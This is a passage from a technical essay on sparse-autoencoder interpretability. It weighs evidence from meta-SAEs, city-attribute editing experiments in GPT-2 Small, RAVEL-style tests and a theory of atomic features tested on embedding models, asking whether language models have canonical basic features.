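$$a\,\mathbf{g} + b\,\mathbf{e} = (a - \mu b)\,\mathbf{g} + b\,(\mathbf{e} + \mu\,\mathbf{g})$$

The Einstein direction has no German component on the left side and μ units of it on the right, but both sides give exactly the same activation. As long as *a* stays above μ*b*, both latents also fire on the same texts. If μ*b* equals *a*, the German latent stops firing on Einstein, which is absorption. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses an identity of this kind to show that directions are not unique when one feature implies another.

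So the amount of "German" in the Einstein direction partly reflects how the SAE divides a fixed total between two latents. A meta-SAE takes only the decoder directions as input, so we can't use its decomposition to tell the effect of that division from a fact about GPT-2.

The parts probably also depend on the meta-SAE weighting rare and common latents equally. If they were the language model's basic units, reweighting the latents' directions shouldn't change them much, but neither publication reports trying this.

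### Parts that are broader than the whole

The 73% score on the multiple-choice test suggests that most of the meta-latents mean something. It is less clear that they are *parts* of a latent's meaning in the sense that step 2 requires.

The traditional way to divide a concept is to define it. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls the classical theory, "bachelor" consists of "unmarried" and "man", which together pick out all bachelors and nobody else. The Einstein list doesn't pick out Einstein alone, because Paul Ehrlich, who worked in medicine, was also a prominent German scientist whose name starts with E. The encyclopedia also notes that theories of conceptual structure have mostly dealt with categories, not individuals, so philosophy offers no standard list of parts to compare with the meta-SAE's.

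"Words starting with a capital E" is useful to a system that predicts text, but it isn't part of the concept of Einstein. A language model may therefore divide a concept differently than a person would.

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that meta-latents may not be at a lower level than latents. Einstein is more specific than "man" and may be the better unit in some contexts. We would probably want a single unit for Einstein to explain why a model continues a sentence with "relativity", but "man" is enough to explain why it continues with "he".

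Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, build this dependence into their definition. A unit is atomic if an explanation assigns responsibility to it directly, without dividing it further at the chosen level of description. Einstein can then be atomic in an explanation about people and compound in one about nationalities. The rule is sensible for writing explanations, but it gives up the idea that atomicity is a fact about the model. Zhang and Wang also say that their criteria are not sufficient for causal use, which depends on what later layers do with a feature.

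### Whether any list would decompose

A reader of the meta-SAE post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE might work even on an ideal dictionary if the data contained rare events or properties it could ignore with little error. If so, a successful decomposition wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the original latents. One author replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was unsure whether such a dictionary was possible or desirable.

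The objection is weak if the ideal directions are unrelated. A meta-SAE that copied 2,304 of 49,152 random directions and used them to approximate the rest would explain only about 10% of the variance, whereas the real one explains 55%. Training also weights all latents equally, so a meta-SAE is penalized as much for ignoring a latent that is rare in text as for ignoring a common one.

But atomic directions may be related. Suppose a model represents 20 scientists with the directions

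$$\mathbf{d}_i = \frac{\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{u}_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where **s** is common to all of them, each **u**ᵢ belongs to one scientist, and all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A meta-latent along **s** would capture half of every direction's squared length. Yet no scientist's direction is a sum of the others. The 20 directions even satisfy the formal condition on atoms in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which requires that a small set of them never comes close to cancelling out. A model might have a good reason for this arrangement, because a later layer could detect "scientist" along **s** without a separate connection for each person.

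The author's reply excludes such a family by definition, because the family's members share a component. Levinson makes a similar assumption by penalising latents that a meta-SAE can easily rebuild. It is reasonable to design a dictionary this way, but that doesn't establish that the language model represents information the same way.

Geometry also doesn't determine which directions are the parts. For example, latents for a blue square, a blue circle and a blue triangle could each be an equal mixture of a colour and a shape. Adding the three in equal amounts reinforces blue, because all of them contain it, while each shape appears only once. With the best scaling, the sum captures 75% of the squared length of the "blue" direction. By the standard that makes Einstein a compound, "blue" is then a compound of coloured shapes. Leask and colleagues treat the latents of small SAEs as the parts,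 whereas *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* treats them as the compounds.

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues claim only that meta-latents are plausibly "more atomic" than latents, and say that meta-latents may themselves be common combinations of combinations. They would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. They also don't expect that stacking further meta-SAEs would eventually produce indivisible units.

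### From directions to effects

A latent can point in almost the same direction as a feature and still have no effect when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy model with 22 known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 had no effect. Bal also checked 83 concepts in a public GPT-2 Small SAE and found matching latents for seven, one of which was inert.

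Some of these failures arise because Bal's measure ignores sign. When two features lie at opposite ends of one axis, the measure counts a latent for one as a match for the other, even though the latent never fires for that other feature. Signed cosine similarity would exclude those cases. In five such pairs, removing the latent had no effect on the feature, but pushing the activation along the latent's direction changed the feature strongly. Steering therefore shows how a model responds to a direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the latent.

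*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) points the same way, but its evidence is harder to interpret. It reports that in a toy model with 64 dimensions and 500 features, 50 of them causal, SAEs of eight widths recovered none of the causal directions, even at a cosine threshold of 0.3. About one in 130 random directions in 64 dimensions would pass that threshold, so an SAE with several hundred latents should have some matches by luck. The result may therefore reflect the scoring more than what SAEs learn.

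### Editing Tokyo towards Paris

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues ran a causal experiment that the later ICLR paper leaves out. It is an informal, simplified version of the RAVEL benchmark. They chose Paris, Tokyo and Cairo because each city's name, country, language, continent and currency is a single token. GPT-2 Small is poor at generating these facts, so they compared the log-probabilities of the three cities' answers. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable answer.

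The 49,152-latent SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. The first edit set the Tokyo latent to zero at every token position and held the Paris latent at its strength on texts about Paris. The second edit changed only some of the meta-latents that make up the Tokyo direction.

| Question about Tokyo | Unedited | Whole latents swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan −11.1, France −16.9 | Japan −19.3, France −10.0 | Japan −12.3, France −13.3 |
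| Language | Japanese −9.6, French −16.4 | Japanese −14.1, French −9.9 | Japanese −12.2, French −10.9 |
| Continent | Asia −12.4, Europe −14.8 | Asia −14.6, Europe −13.3 | Asia −13.1, Europe −14.4 |
| Currency | Yen −11.2, Euro −15.0 | Yen −13.2, Euro −12.4 | Yen −13.3, Euro −11.5 |

Swapping whole latents makes Paris's answer the most probable of the three on every question. The meta-latent edit makes French and the euro more probable than Japanese and the yen, but the model still places Tokyo in Japan and Asia. If that result is reliable, part of a latent controls some facts and not others, which is the kind of evidence the argument lacks.

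The Tokyo direction has four active meta-latents: references to cities, names starting with T, references to Japan, and suffixes with an "i" and a final "o". Paris also has the cities meta-latent, along with four others: "-us" substrings, French cities and regions, features of Romance-language words such as accents, and capital cities. The labels are rough, since the "capital cities" meta-latent is not active on Tokyo. None of the labels is about currency.

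To make an edit, the researchers rebuilt the Tokyo direction from its meta-latents, setting some of them to zero and adding some of Paris's. They then rescaled the result to a standard length. They tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents and found four that changed at least one attribute in a new pattern:

| Attributes changed | Removed from Tokyo | Added from Paris |
|---|---|---|
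| Currency | Nothing | All four meta-latents that Tokyo lacks |
| Language and currency | Cities, T-names, Japan | Romance-language words |
| Country, language and currency | Cities, T-names, Japan | "-us" substrings |
| All four | Cities, T-names, Japan | French cities and regions |

There are 15 ways to change one or more of four attributes, and 11 of them could not be achieved. The four successful edits form a sequence in which each edit changes everything the previous one did and one more attribute. No edit changed the language without also changing the currency, or the continent without also changing the other three attributes.

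The order in which the facts flip is some evidence that different meta-latents carry different information. If the edits were only weaker versions of the full swap, each fact would flip once the direction was Parisian enough. Suppose the log-probability gap between the two answers moved in a straight line from its unedited value to its fully swapped value for every fact. The country would then flip first, 38% of the way along, and the currency last, at 81%. In the edits, the currency flips first and the country flips after the language. GPT-2 doesn't respond in straight lines, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

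The separation is much less clean than the list of winning answers suggests. In the edit that keeps Tokyo in Japan, Japan's lead over France shrinks from 5.8 to 1.0. With natural logarithms, the odds fall from about 330 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The country gap changes by 4.8, almost as much as the currency gap, which changes by 5.5. The researchers describe some of these results as marginal. All the answers are also very improbable. The most probable one in the table has a probability of about 1 in 14,000, so the edits change the ranking of words that GPT-2 would hardly ever produce here.

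Adding the "-us" meta-latent makes the language model place Tokyo in France but still in Asia, and nothing in the meta-latent's label explains why. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest that Paris is the only major capital with this ending, apart from Vilnius and Damascus, but find the explanation unsatisfactory. Paris ends in "-is", though elsewhere they call it an "-us" sound. The edit also removes the meta-latent for cities, which leaves only the "-us" meta-latent and the one for suffixes like Tokyo's, and apparently neither refers to France or to cities.

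The label may be incomplete. Rescaling may also contribute. If the two remaining meta-latents are perpendicular and each has an activation of about 0.3, rescaling makes them 2.4 times as strong. The published description of the procedure includes no step that restores the part of the Tokyo direction that the meta-latents don't explain, and losing that part could by itself weaken the link to Japan. One simple control would be to rebuild the direction from all four of Tokyo's own meta-latents and ask the same questions. Another, which the post also doesn't report, would be to remove the same three meta-latents and add one unrelated to France.

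The search was also large for a small test. Removing any subset of Tokyo's four meta-latents and adding any subset of the four that only Paris has gives 256 combinations. The researchers chose the successful edits using the same questions they report results on, and the post gives results for only one pair of cities in one direction. They did not measure how the edits affected the rest of GPT-2's output, and they say the method needs further validation.

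### Larger tests on cities

RAVEL itself is much stricter. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, collected 3,552 cities with 150 prompt templates, along with four other types of entity. Their basic operation is an interchange intervention: run the model on a text about Tokyo, record part of its activation, and insert the recorded values while the model processes a text about Paris. Because the inserted values come from a real text, the part takes a value that the model actually produces. Two scores then measure the result:

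$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Cause is how often the intended attribute changes to the other city's value. Isolation is how often the other attributes stay as they were.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a reduced version on the same language model. They used 40 cities and 3,200 interventions, half aimed at the country and half at the continent. For each of four public SAEs, they trained a mask to select the latents to swap. The lower reference point was the same procedure applied to neurons, and the upper one was distributed alignment search, a supervised method that rotates activation space to find axes that control one attribute.

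The supervised method scored about 95% in the first seven layers and the neurons about 70%. The best SAE matched the neurons, and the other three did worse. Doing nothing would score about 50%, since one attribute is supposed to stay the same.

The supervised method's results are better evidence than the Tokyo edits that GPT-2's representation of a city has causally separate parts. At layer 1, the method changed the continent correctly 94% of the time while preserving the country 99% of the time, whereas no combination of meta-latents changed the continent alone. But the test used the same 40 cities for training and evaluation, which may overstate the accuracy of a method with many parameters. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, also found that methods can generally separate a city's country, continent and language.

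The parts that the supervised method found don't look like meta-latents, which are single directions. At layer 1, the method swapped about 160 of 768 axes for the continent and about 580 for the country. It didn't minimize the number of axes, so these numbers may exaggerate the size of the parts. It also operates on the whole activation, not on one latent's decoder direction. The result therefore supports the claim that "Tokyo" has causally separate parts in GPT-2, but not that a meta-SAE finds them.

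### Does "Einstein" contain "German"?

Even a clean edit would not settle what it means for one concept to be part of another. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues borrow two answers from philosophy, the containment model and the inferential model. Laurence and Margolis (1999) distinguish these two models of how concepts can have structure in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*.

In the containment model, a complex concept has simpler ones as parts, so it can't occur without them. Nobody can think "dropped the accordion" without thinking "accordion", just as nobody can say the phrase without saying the word. In the inferential model, a concept has a privileged link to others, usually a disposition to infer them. A person who thinks something is red is disposed to infer that it has a colour, but can think "red" without thinking "colour".

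On the containment model, "Einstein contains German" means that the representation of Germany is present whenever the representation of Einstein is. The decoder direction seems to fit this, because activating the Einstein latent always adds some of the German direction. But by the identity above, another SAE could store that component in a separate German latent. The claim must therefore be about GPT-2's activations on texts about Einstein, which are the same whichever SAE is used. If it is true, the German component should be present even in a sentence about Einstein and relativity, where nationality is irrelevant.

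On the inferential model, GPT-2 could have an undivided representation of Einstein and infer "German" in a later layer when a prompt calls for it. The overlap between the "Einstein" and "German" directions might make that inference easy. Removing the overlap would then weaken the inference without turning "Einstein" into a different concept. Such links can also run both ways, from Einstein to physics and from physics to Einstein. There would then be no bottom level, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest that latents might be better described as nodes in a cyclic graph than as a hierarchy.

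They lean towards containment when they call some latents more atomic than others, but don't commit to either model. Laurence and Margolis favour treating concepts as atomic representations linked to several kinds of structure. On that view, Einstein could be a basic unit and still have every association the meta-SAE found.

The city edits can't distinguish between the models. France is in Europe, so a language model that represents Tokyo as a French city in Asia has not inferred the continent from the country. This could mean that country and continent are separate parts, or that the edit was too weak or too unusual to trigger the inference.

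### Evidence for causal atomicity

A convincing test of the Einstein decomposition would choose the parts in advance. If the German meta-latent stands for nationality, replacing it with the corresponding part of a Polish scientist's direction should change the model's answers about where Einstein came from, but not about his field or fame. The same rule for finding the part should work on scientists and prompts that weren't used to choose the rule, as in RAVEL's separate tests on new entities and new contexts. *SAEBench* (2025) already trains masks that transfer latents between cities and scores both the intended change and the side effects, so a similar procedure could compare meta-latents with random directions and with the latents of a small SAE.

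Such a test would show that the model *can* respond to the part separately. To show that it normally does, researchers would also have to find texts in which the part varies while the rest stays the same, and later model components whose output varies with the part. Chanin and colleagues' latent for "short" is a partial example, because its effect on the model's spelling answer depended on its "starts with S" component and not on the rest of its direction.

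Showing that a latent *is* atomic is harder, because it requires showing that no such part exists. Huang and colleagues point out that a failure to separate two attributes can be evidence of how a model organises its knowledge. But the method may also be at fault, as it was when SAEs couldn't separate country from continent in GPT-2. A failed search for parts would be good evidence that a latent is atomic only if the same search succeeded on latents with known parts, such as the one for "short".

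## Uniqueness: the case that atomic features exist and wide dictionaries recover them

A canonical set of units would not depend on how a researcher trained the dictionary. But SAE latents change with dictionary size and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also found that two SAEs differing only in random seed, each with about 131,000 latents, shared just 30% of their latents.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University argue, by contrast, that a language model can have one fixed set of basic features even though SAEs vary, because each dictionary recovers only part of the set and a wider one recovers more. They prove when this would happen, with proofs verified by the proof checker Lean, and test it experimentally on two models that turn whole texts into vectors.

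### The most economical dictionary

The theory starts from a postulate about the activation *f*(*x*) that a language model produces for an input *x*:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The *M* columns of *A* are the directions **a**ᵢ of the atomic features, or atoms, and each has length 1. The numbers *zᵢ*(*x*) give the strength of each atom on input *x*. They are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero on any input. This is an exact version of the strong claim that Smith doubted, since it treats the whole activation as a sum of directions.

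The atoms must also be far enough apart that no two descriptions with up to *K* atoms each give nearly the same activation. The difference between two such descriptions has at most 2*K* nonzero entries, so the formal condition is that for some fixed γ above zero,

$$\|A\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\| \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

The nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes fails this condition if two latents may be active at once. A red square plus a blue circle gives the same sum as a red circle plus a blue square, so one activation has two descriptions.

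Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with any other dictionary that also reconstructs every activation exactly and whose directions are separated in the same sense. The other dictionary needs at least *K* active latents. If it has fewer than *M* latents in total, it must use at least 2*K* of them on some inputs. If it has the same *M* and *K*, it is the atomic dictionary, perhaps with its latents in a different order.

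This requires rich inputs, meaning that every set of *K* atoms occurs together in some possible input and that their strengths vary too much for a finite number of smaller subspaces to contain them all. In the proof for a rival dictionary of equal size, richness ensures that for any *K* atoms, *K* of the rival's latents span the same *K*-dimensional subspace. If two sets of *K* atoms share only one atom, their subspaces meet in that atom's line, so the rival must also have a latent on that line.

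The example of colours and shapes shows what happens without richness. If "blue" and "square" always have strength 1, all blue squares give the same activation, and the nine-latent dictionary describes each object with one latent instead of the two that the supposed atoms need. Once the two strengths vary separately, the blue squares spread over a plane and a single direction can't describe them.

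Hierarchies also break the richness condition. A text about a dog is always about an animal, so the atom "dog" never occurs without the atom "animal". Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to many of the features researchers care about, and Peng and colleagues treat hierarchies separately.

Continuous features are another difficulty. If a feature forms a ring in a plane, centred on zero, covering the ring with positive strengths takes at least three directions, and three directions in a plane always satisfy a linear relation that the separation condition forbids. Peng and colleagues reply that rings can arise from atoms with separate directions. They took twelve month-related latents from a wide SAE, plotted only the latents' activations on the 366 dates of the year, and obtained a ring. This shows that a ring doesn't refute the theory, though the twelve latents could each cover part of a continuous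 feature.

### Why a small dictionary would contain atoms

No real SAE reconstructs activations exactly, and nobody knows *M*. The theory therefore needs a result about dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right, which the paper calls the recovery principle. Its example is a person who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and wants to describe the view with a small vocabulary.

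The word "sidewalktree" would make the usual description shorter. But describing a tree alone would take two words instead of one: "sidewalktree" and another word for the absence of a sidewalk. Since this vocabulary has as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk", separate words are better as long as trees and sidewalks also appear apart.

By the recovery principle, a dictionary of *m* latents contains a close match for atom *i* whenever

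$$p_i \;\ge\; C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, and *T*(*m*) adds up the shares of all atoms after the *m* most common ones. As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks, and the recovered atoms form a longer and longer stretch of the list, starting from the most common. The result (Theorem 2) has these assumptions:

- The postulate holds exactly, and every input has exactly *K* active atoms.
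- The SAE may use *K* active latents per input, the same number as the true description.
- Each atom appears without any given other atom in at least a fixed share of its occurrences.
- The strengths of the active atoms vary over their whole range, and no combination of strengths is far rarer or more common than the others.
- The SAE's own directions satisfy the separation condition, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

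The requirement that atoms sometimes appear apart is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two true features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The sparsity assumption explains most of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 SAEs are penalized for all activity, so a latent for a common combination of atoms always lowers the penalty. The theorem instead allows up to *K* active latents without penalty. The atoms already fit within that limit, so merging two of them only frees a slot that isn't needed. If the limit is below *K*, slots are scarce and learning combinations becomes useful again.

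The theorem also relies heavily on the separation condition on the SAE. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" violates this condition, because the third direction is a sum of the other two. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption a form of composition that ordinary SAE training allows. Some evidence suggests that a milder condition is realistic. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require separation only for combinations of latents that occur in the data, and report that the dictionaries of their modified SAEs approximately satisfy this requirement.

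The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th most common atom falls as *i*<sup>−α</sup>, with α above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with dictionary width *m* as *m*<sup>1−1/α</sup>. At α = 1.6, a dictionary 32 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only 3.7 times as many atoms. For *K* = 32, the formulas in the proof also make the constant *C* larger than 10<sup>3000</sup>, so the bound guarantees nothing at any practical size. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and rely on simulations to show that SAEs do much better.

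In the simulations, each input was a sum of 8 atoms out of 4,096, in a space of 512 dimensions. With the right number of active latents and α = 1.6, for about 95% of the latents in a narrow SAE, every wider SAE had a latent that fired in nearly the same way. This share was much lower when far too few latents were active. Synthetic results vary with the set-up, however. In Korznikov and colleagues' set-up, SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

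### Tests on two embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mostly so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Peng and colleagues embedded about 90 million texts with each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They then trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. Each text activated 32 latents in the SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 128 in the two widest, and 64 in the sizes between.

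If wider dictionaries keep the common atoms, many directions in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. The authors counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match and paired latents one to one:

| Latents | Matched under another seed (Gemini) | Matched in every wider SAE (Gemini) | Matched in every wider SAE (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
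| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persist through five doublings of width, which is good evidence that widening does more than replace broad latents with narrower ones. The appearance of novel latents is compatible with this result, because the theory predicts that a wider dictionary keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones.

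The table also shows why a reproducible latent need not be atomic. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, 92% of directions reappear under another seed, but only 59% appear in all the wider dictionaries. So at least a third of that dictionary is reproducible but specific to a size or sparsity setting. At 32,768 latents, by contrast, almost half the directions change with the seed alone.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also too loose to identify atoms, since an equal mixture of two atoms just passes it. The 70% figure measures how many directions roughly survive, so the share that are atoms could be lower.

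The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. The paper tests this with SAEs of 16,384 latents trained on five mixes of its data, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of mixes. The baseline was principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these matched, with a median of 1%.

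Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they must all be perpendicular, so a small change in the data can rotate many of them at once. The seed results are a more useful comparison. Two Gemini SAEs of this size trained on the same data would probably match on between 55% and 87% of directions, so the highest cross-data figures are fairly close to the match expected from retraining alone. But the full mix contains all the others, and pairs that overlap in this way may account for the highest figures.

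Latents that fired more often were much more likely to have a match in the other data mix. When a matched latent was paired with an unmatched one, the matched latent was the more frequent one in 84% to 93% of pairs. The recovery principle predicts this, but latents that fire often also get more training examples and might be more stable for that reason alone.

The most surprising prediction is that a wide enough SAE will have separate latents for a parent atom and each of its children. In the hierarchies of Theorem 3, each parent has two children and is active whenever either child is. Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on word prefixes, countries and continents, and the classification of species. For each category, they selected the latent that best identified its members in one part of the data and computed its F1 score on the rest. F1 reaches 1 only if the latent fires on every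 member and on nothing else. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The widest Gemini dictionary also contains readable chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns", where the broad latent usually fires together with the narrow one. No SAE reliably detected the continent from a city's name alone, so the geography result relies on embeddings of questions such as "what continent is Paris in".

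A stronger form of uniqueness would require different models to have the same atoms. Comparing when latents fire in the widest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries gives about 11,000 matching pairs at a correlation of 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary, and 27,000 at a correlation of 0.5. So the two models share some concepts, but most latents have no close counterpart.

### Splitting that reverses

Earlier work found that broad latents split as dictionaries grow. The atomic theory has to explain where they go, and it predicts that they come back. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words that start with "a". The table shows how often the best general "a" latent in each Gemini dictionary fires on four groups of these words:

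| Latents | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of the cases the general latent misses, which is feature absorption. In the widest dictionary, the general latent again fires on nearly every case, alongside latents for the individual prefixes.

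To explain this, the authors propose a molecular model, in which a molecule is a learned direction that adds several atoms together. Suppose every input is a cat or a dog, represented as "pet" plus "cat" or "pet" plus "dog", with all strengths equal to 1 and the three atoms perpendicular. The best dictionary depends on how many latents the SAE can devote to pets:

| Latents for pets | Learned directions, before rescaling | Squared error | Active per input |
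|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 0 | 2 |

The single latent fires on every pet. With two latents, neither fires on every pet, so the general concept seems to have disappeared even though both directions contain it. With three, a general "pet" latent reappears.

However, the third latent doesn't reduce the error in this example, and it doubles the number of active latents. Learning the atoms reduces the error only if "pet" and "cat" vary separately in strength, and the SAE can learn them only if its sparsity limit allows another active latent. Whether the general latent returns therefore depends on sparsity as well as width.

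The experiments confirm this. The two widest dictionaries had 128 active latents per input, while the narrow ones had 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrow dictionaries 128 as well, the dip in the general latent's score disappeared. With enough active latents, an SAE can activate "a" and "ab" together instead of merging them. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from overly tight sparsity, in line with *Sparse but Wrong*.

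The general latent returned in the dictionaries where the sparsity limit was also loosest, which weakens the evidence that widening alone brings lost features back. The result suggests that someone who finds an absorbed latent should first try allowing more active latents.

Small dictionaries avoided splitting with 128 active latents but kept more persistent directions with 32. Increasing the number from 32 to 128 reduced the share of persistent directions from 72.6% to 58.7% in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Theorem 2 assumes the same *K* at every width, but the two tests favor different values and the theory gives no direct way to measure *K*, so "well-chosen sparsity" can mean different things in different tests.

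### Which dictionary contains the compounds

Leask and colleagues describe the latents of wide dictionaries as compounds of latents from narrow ones. In the molecular model, by contrast, the narrow dictionary contains the compounds and the wide one contains the atoms. Both sides support their view by writing directions from one dictionary as sums of directions from the other.

As with "blue" and the coloured shapes, such sums can't settle which directions are the parts, and the pet example shows this exactly. Let **s** be the direction of the single latent, **c** and **d** the directions for "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and **r** the direction "cat − dog", all rescaled to length 1. Then

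$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{d}}{\sqrt{3}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{c} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,\mathbf{s} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{r}$$

In the left equation, the narrow dictionary's latent is a compound of two latents from the wider dictionary. In the right equation, a latent from the wider dictionary is a compound of the narrow dictionary's latent and a correction. Both equations hold exactly, because any linear relation can be solved for any vector in it.

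A closer fit is also only weak evidence that the wide latents are atomic. In the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, one latent fires on several senses of "transform". Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from 17 latents of the widest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The largest contributions came from latents for the word itself, the *Transformers* franchise, change in general and electrical transformers. The GPT-2 meta-SAE's fits were much looser, but it used about four parts per direction, chosen from 2,304, while this fit used 17 chosen from 131,072. Peng and colleagues also call the wide latents "proxy atoms", because the procedure assumes, without testing, that they are atomic.

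Hierarchies also make it harder to compare directions. As in the case of Einstein and "German", an SAE can shift part of a parent's direction between the parent and child latents without changing the activation or the inputs on which each latent fires. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees only that an SAE recovers when parent and child features fire, not their directions, but meta-SAEs and direction matching use only the directions. If parent and child are perpendicular, subtracting slightly more than one unit of the parent's direction from the child's pushes the similarity between the two versions of the child below 0.7, so direction matching would treat the same feature in two SAEs as two different features.

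Firing patterns avoid that problem, but they have their own symmetry, because we could describe either set of latents in terms of the other. "Blue square" fires where "blue" and "square" both fire, and "blue" fires where any of the latents for blue shapes fires.

A better test would use new combinations of features. Suppose researchers train SAEs on data with no green triangles and then test them on one. A dictionary of colours and shapes can rebuild it from "green" and "triangle", while a dictionary of coloured shapes has no suitable latent. The equivalent test in a language model would be to hold out texts in which two concepts occur together and compare how well narrow and wide dictionaries of equal sparsity rebuild them, since only atomic latents should transfer to the new pairing.

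The two accounts also make different predictions about wider GPT-2 dictionaries. They may well predict the same thing for the one with 49,152 latents, which resembles the middle row of the pet table. It has only about 42 active latents per input and lacks close matches for many directions that the meta-SAE shares with the 3,072-latent dictionary. Under the molecular model, those directions should return in a wider SAE with more active latents, and a meta-SAE should then explain less of the variance. Leask and colleagues' account would be favoured if the latents kept combining even under a sparsity limit that allows many active latents.

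So far, the evidence for such a reversal comes from the embedding models. Among 22 Gemini latents for prefixes that start with "a", the median cosine similarity between pairs fell from 0.14 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents to 0.01 in the one with 131,072, as would be expected if the latents stop sharing a parent's direction. Here too, the number of active latents doubled along with the width.

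Results from embedding models may not carry over to GPT-2. Leask and colleagues studied activations that represent individual tokens partway through the network, and later layers compute with them. An embedding represents a whole text and is the model's final output. Its atoms could be basic units of what the model represents, but there is no later layer in which to test whether the model uses them separately. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, which the GPT-2 experiments used, as a natural next test.

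### When one dictionary allows several descriptions

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, the SAE might still describe the same activation in different ways. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, any encoder that works has an alternative that is just as accurate but switches on different latents for some inputs. They therefore call an SAE identifiable only if separate runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and the same latent activations, apart from order and sign. An SAE that fails this test can't reliably recover true features, however those are defined.

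Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, build the uniqueness of descriptions into their approach. They call a set of directions atoms if every activation is a sum of at most *K* of them, with no negative amounts, and if any two are nearly perpendicular. They don't measure angles in the usual way, because a researcher could stretch or skew the activation space and undo the change in the output weights without altering anything the model does. Ordinary angles would change, so they define a corrected inner product:

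$$\langle \mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\rangle = \mathbf{d}_i^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{d}_j$$

*D* is the matrix of atoms. Since the atoms are unknown at the start, Hu and colleagues estimate the middle term from 100,000 activations per layer. Let μ be the largest overlap between two atoms under this measure, after rescaling them to length 1. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

then no other combination of *K* atoms gives the same activation. This is a demanding condition. With 20 active atoms, no two may overlap by more than 0.026. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with four times as many atoms as dimensions can't meet it for *K* above 28, however well one arranges the directions.

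In practice, the authors use a looser score, which is roughly the share of cases that satisfy the condition, together with the share of variance that the units explain:

| Units | Variance explained | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of existing SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| The authors' atoms | 99.9% | 99.85% |

The last row averages over nearly all layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The atoms come from SAEs that set any activation below a threshold to zero. These units also scored higher for monosemanticity in a test with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

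The high scores don't establish a canonical set. The activations come from about 20,000 entity names, a much narrower range than ordinary text. Hu and colleagues also found that reconstruction was good only when the SAE's size kept up with the amount of data, whereas the size needed to capture a fixed set of atoms should eventually level off. They infer that more data contain more atoms, but the SAE may instead be partly memorising its examples, as in Gao's case of one latent per data point.

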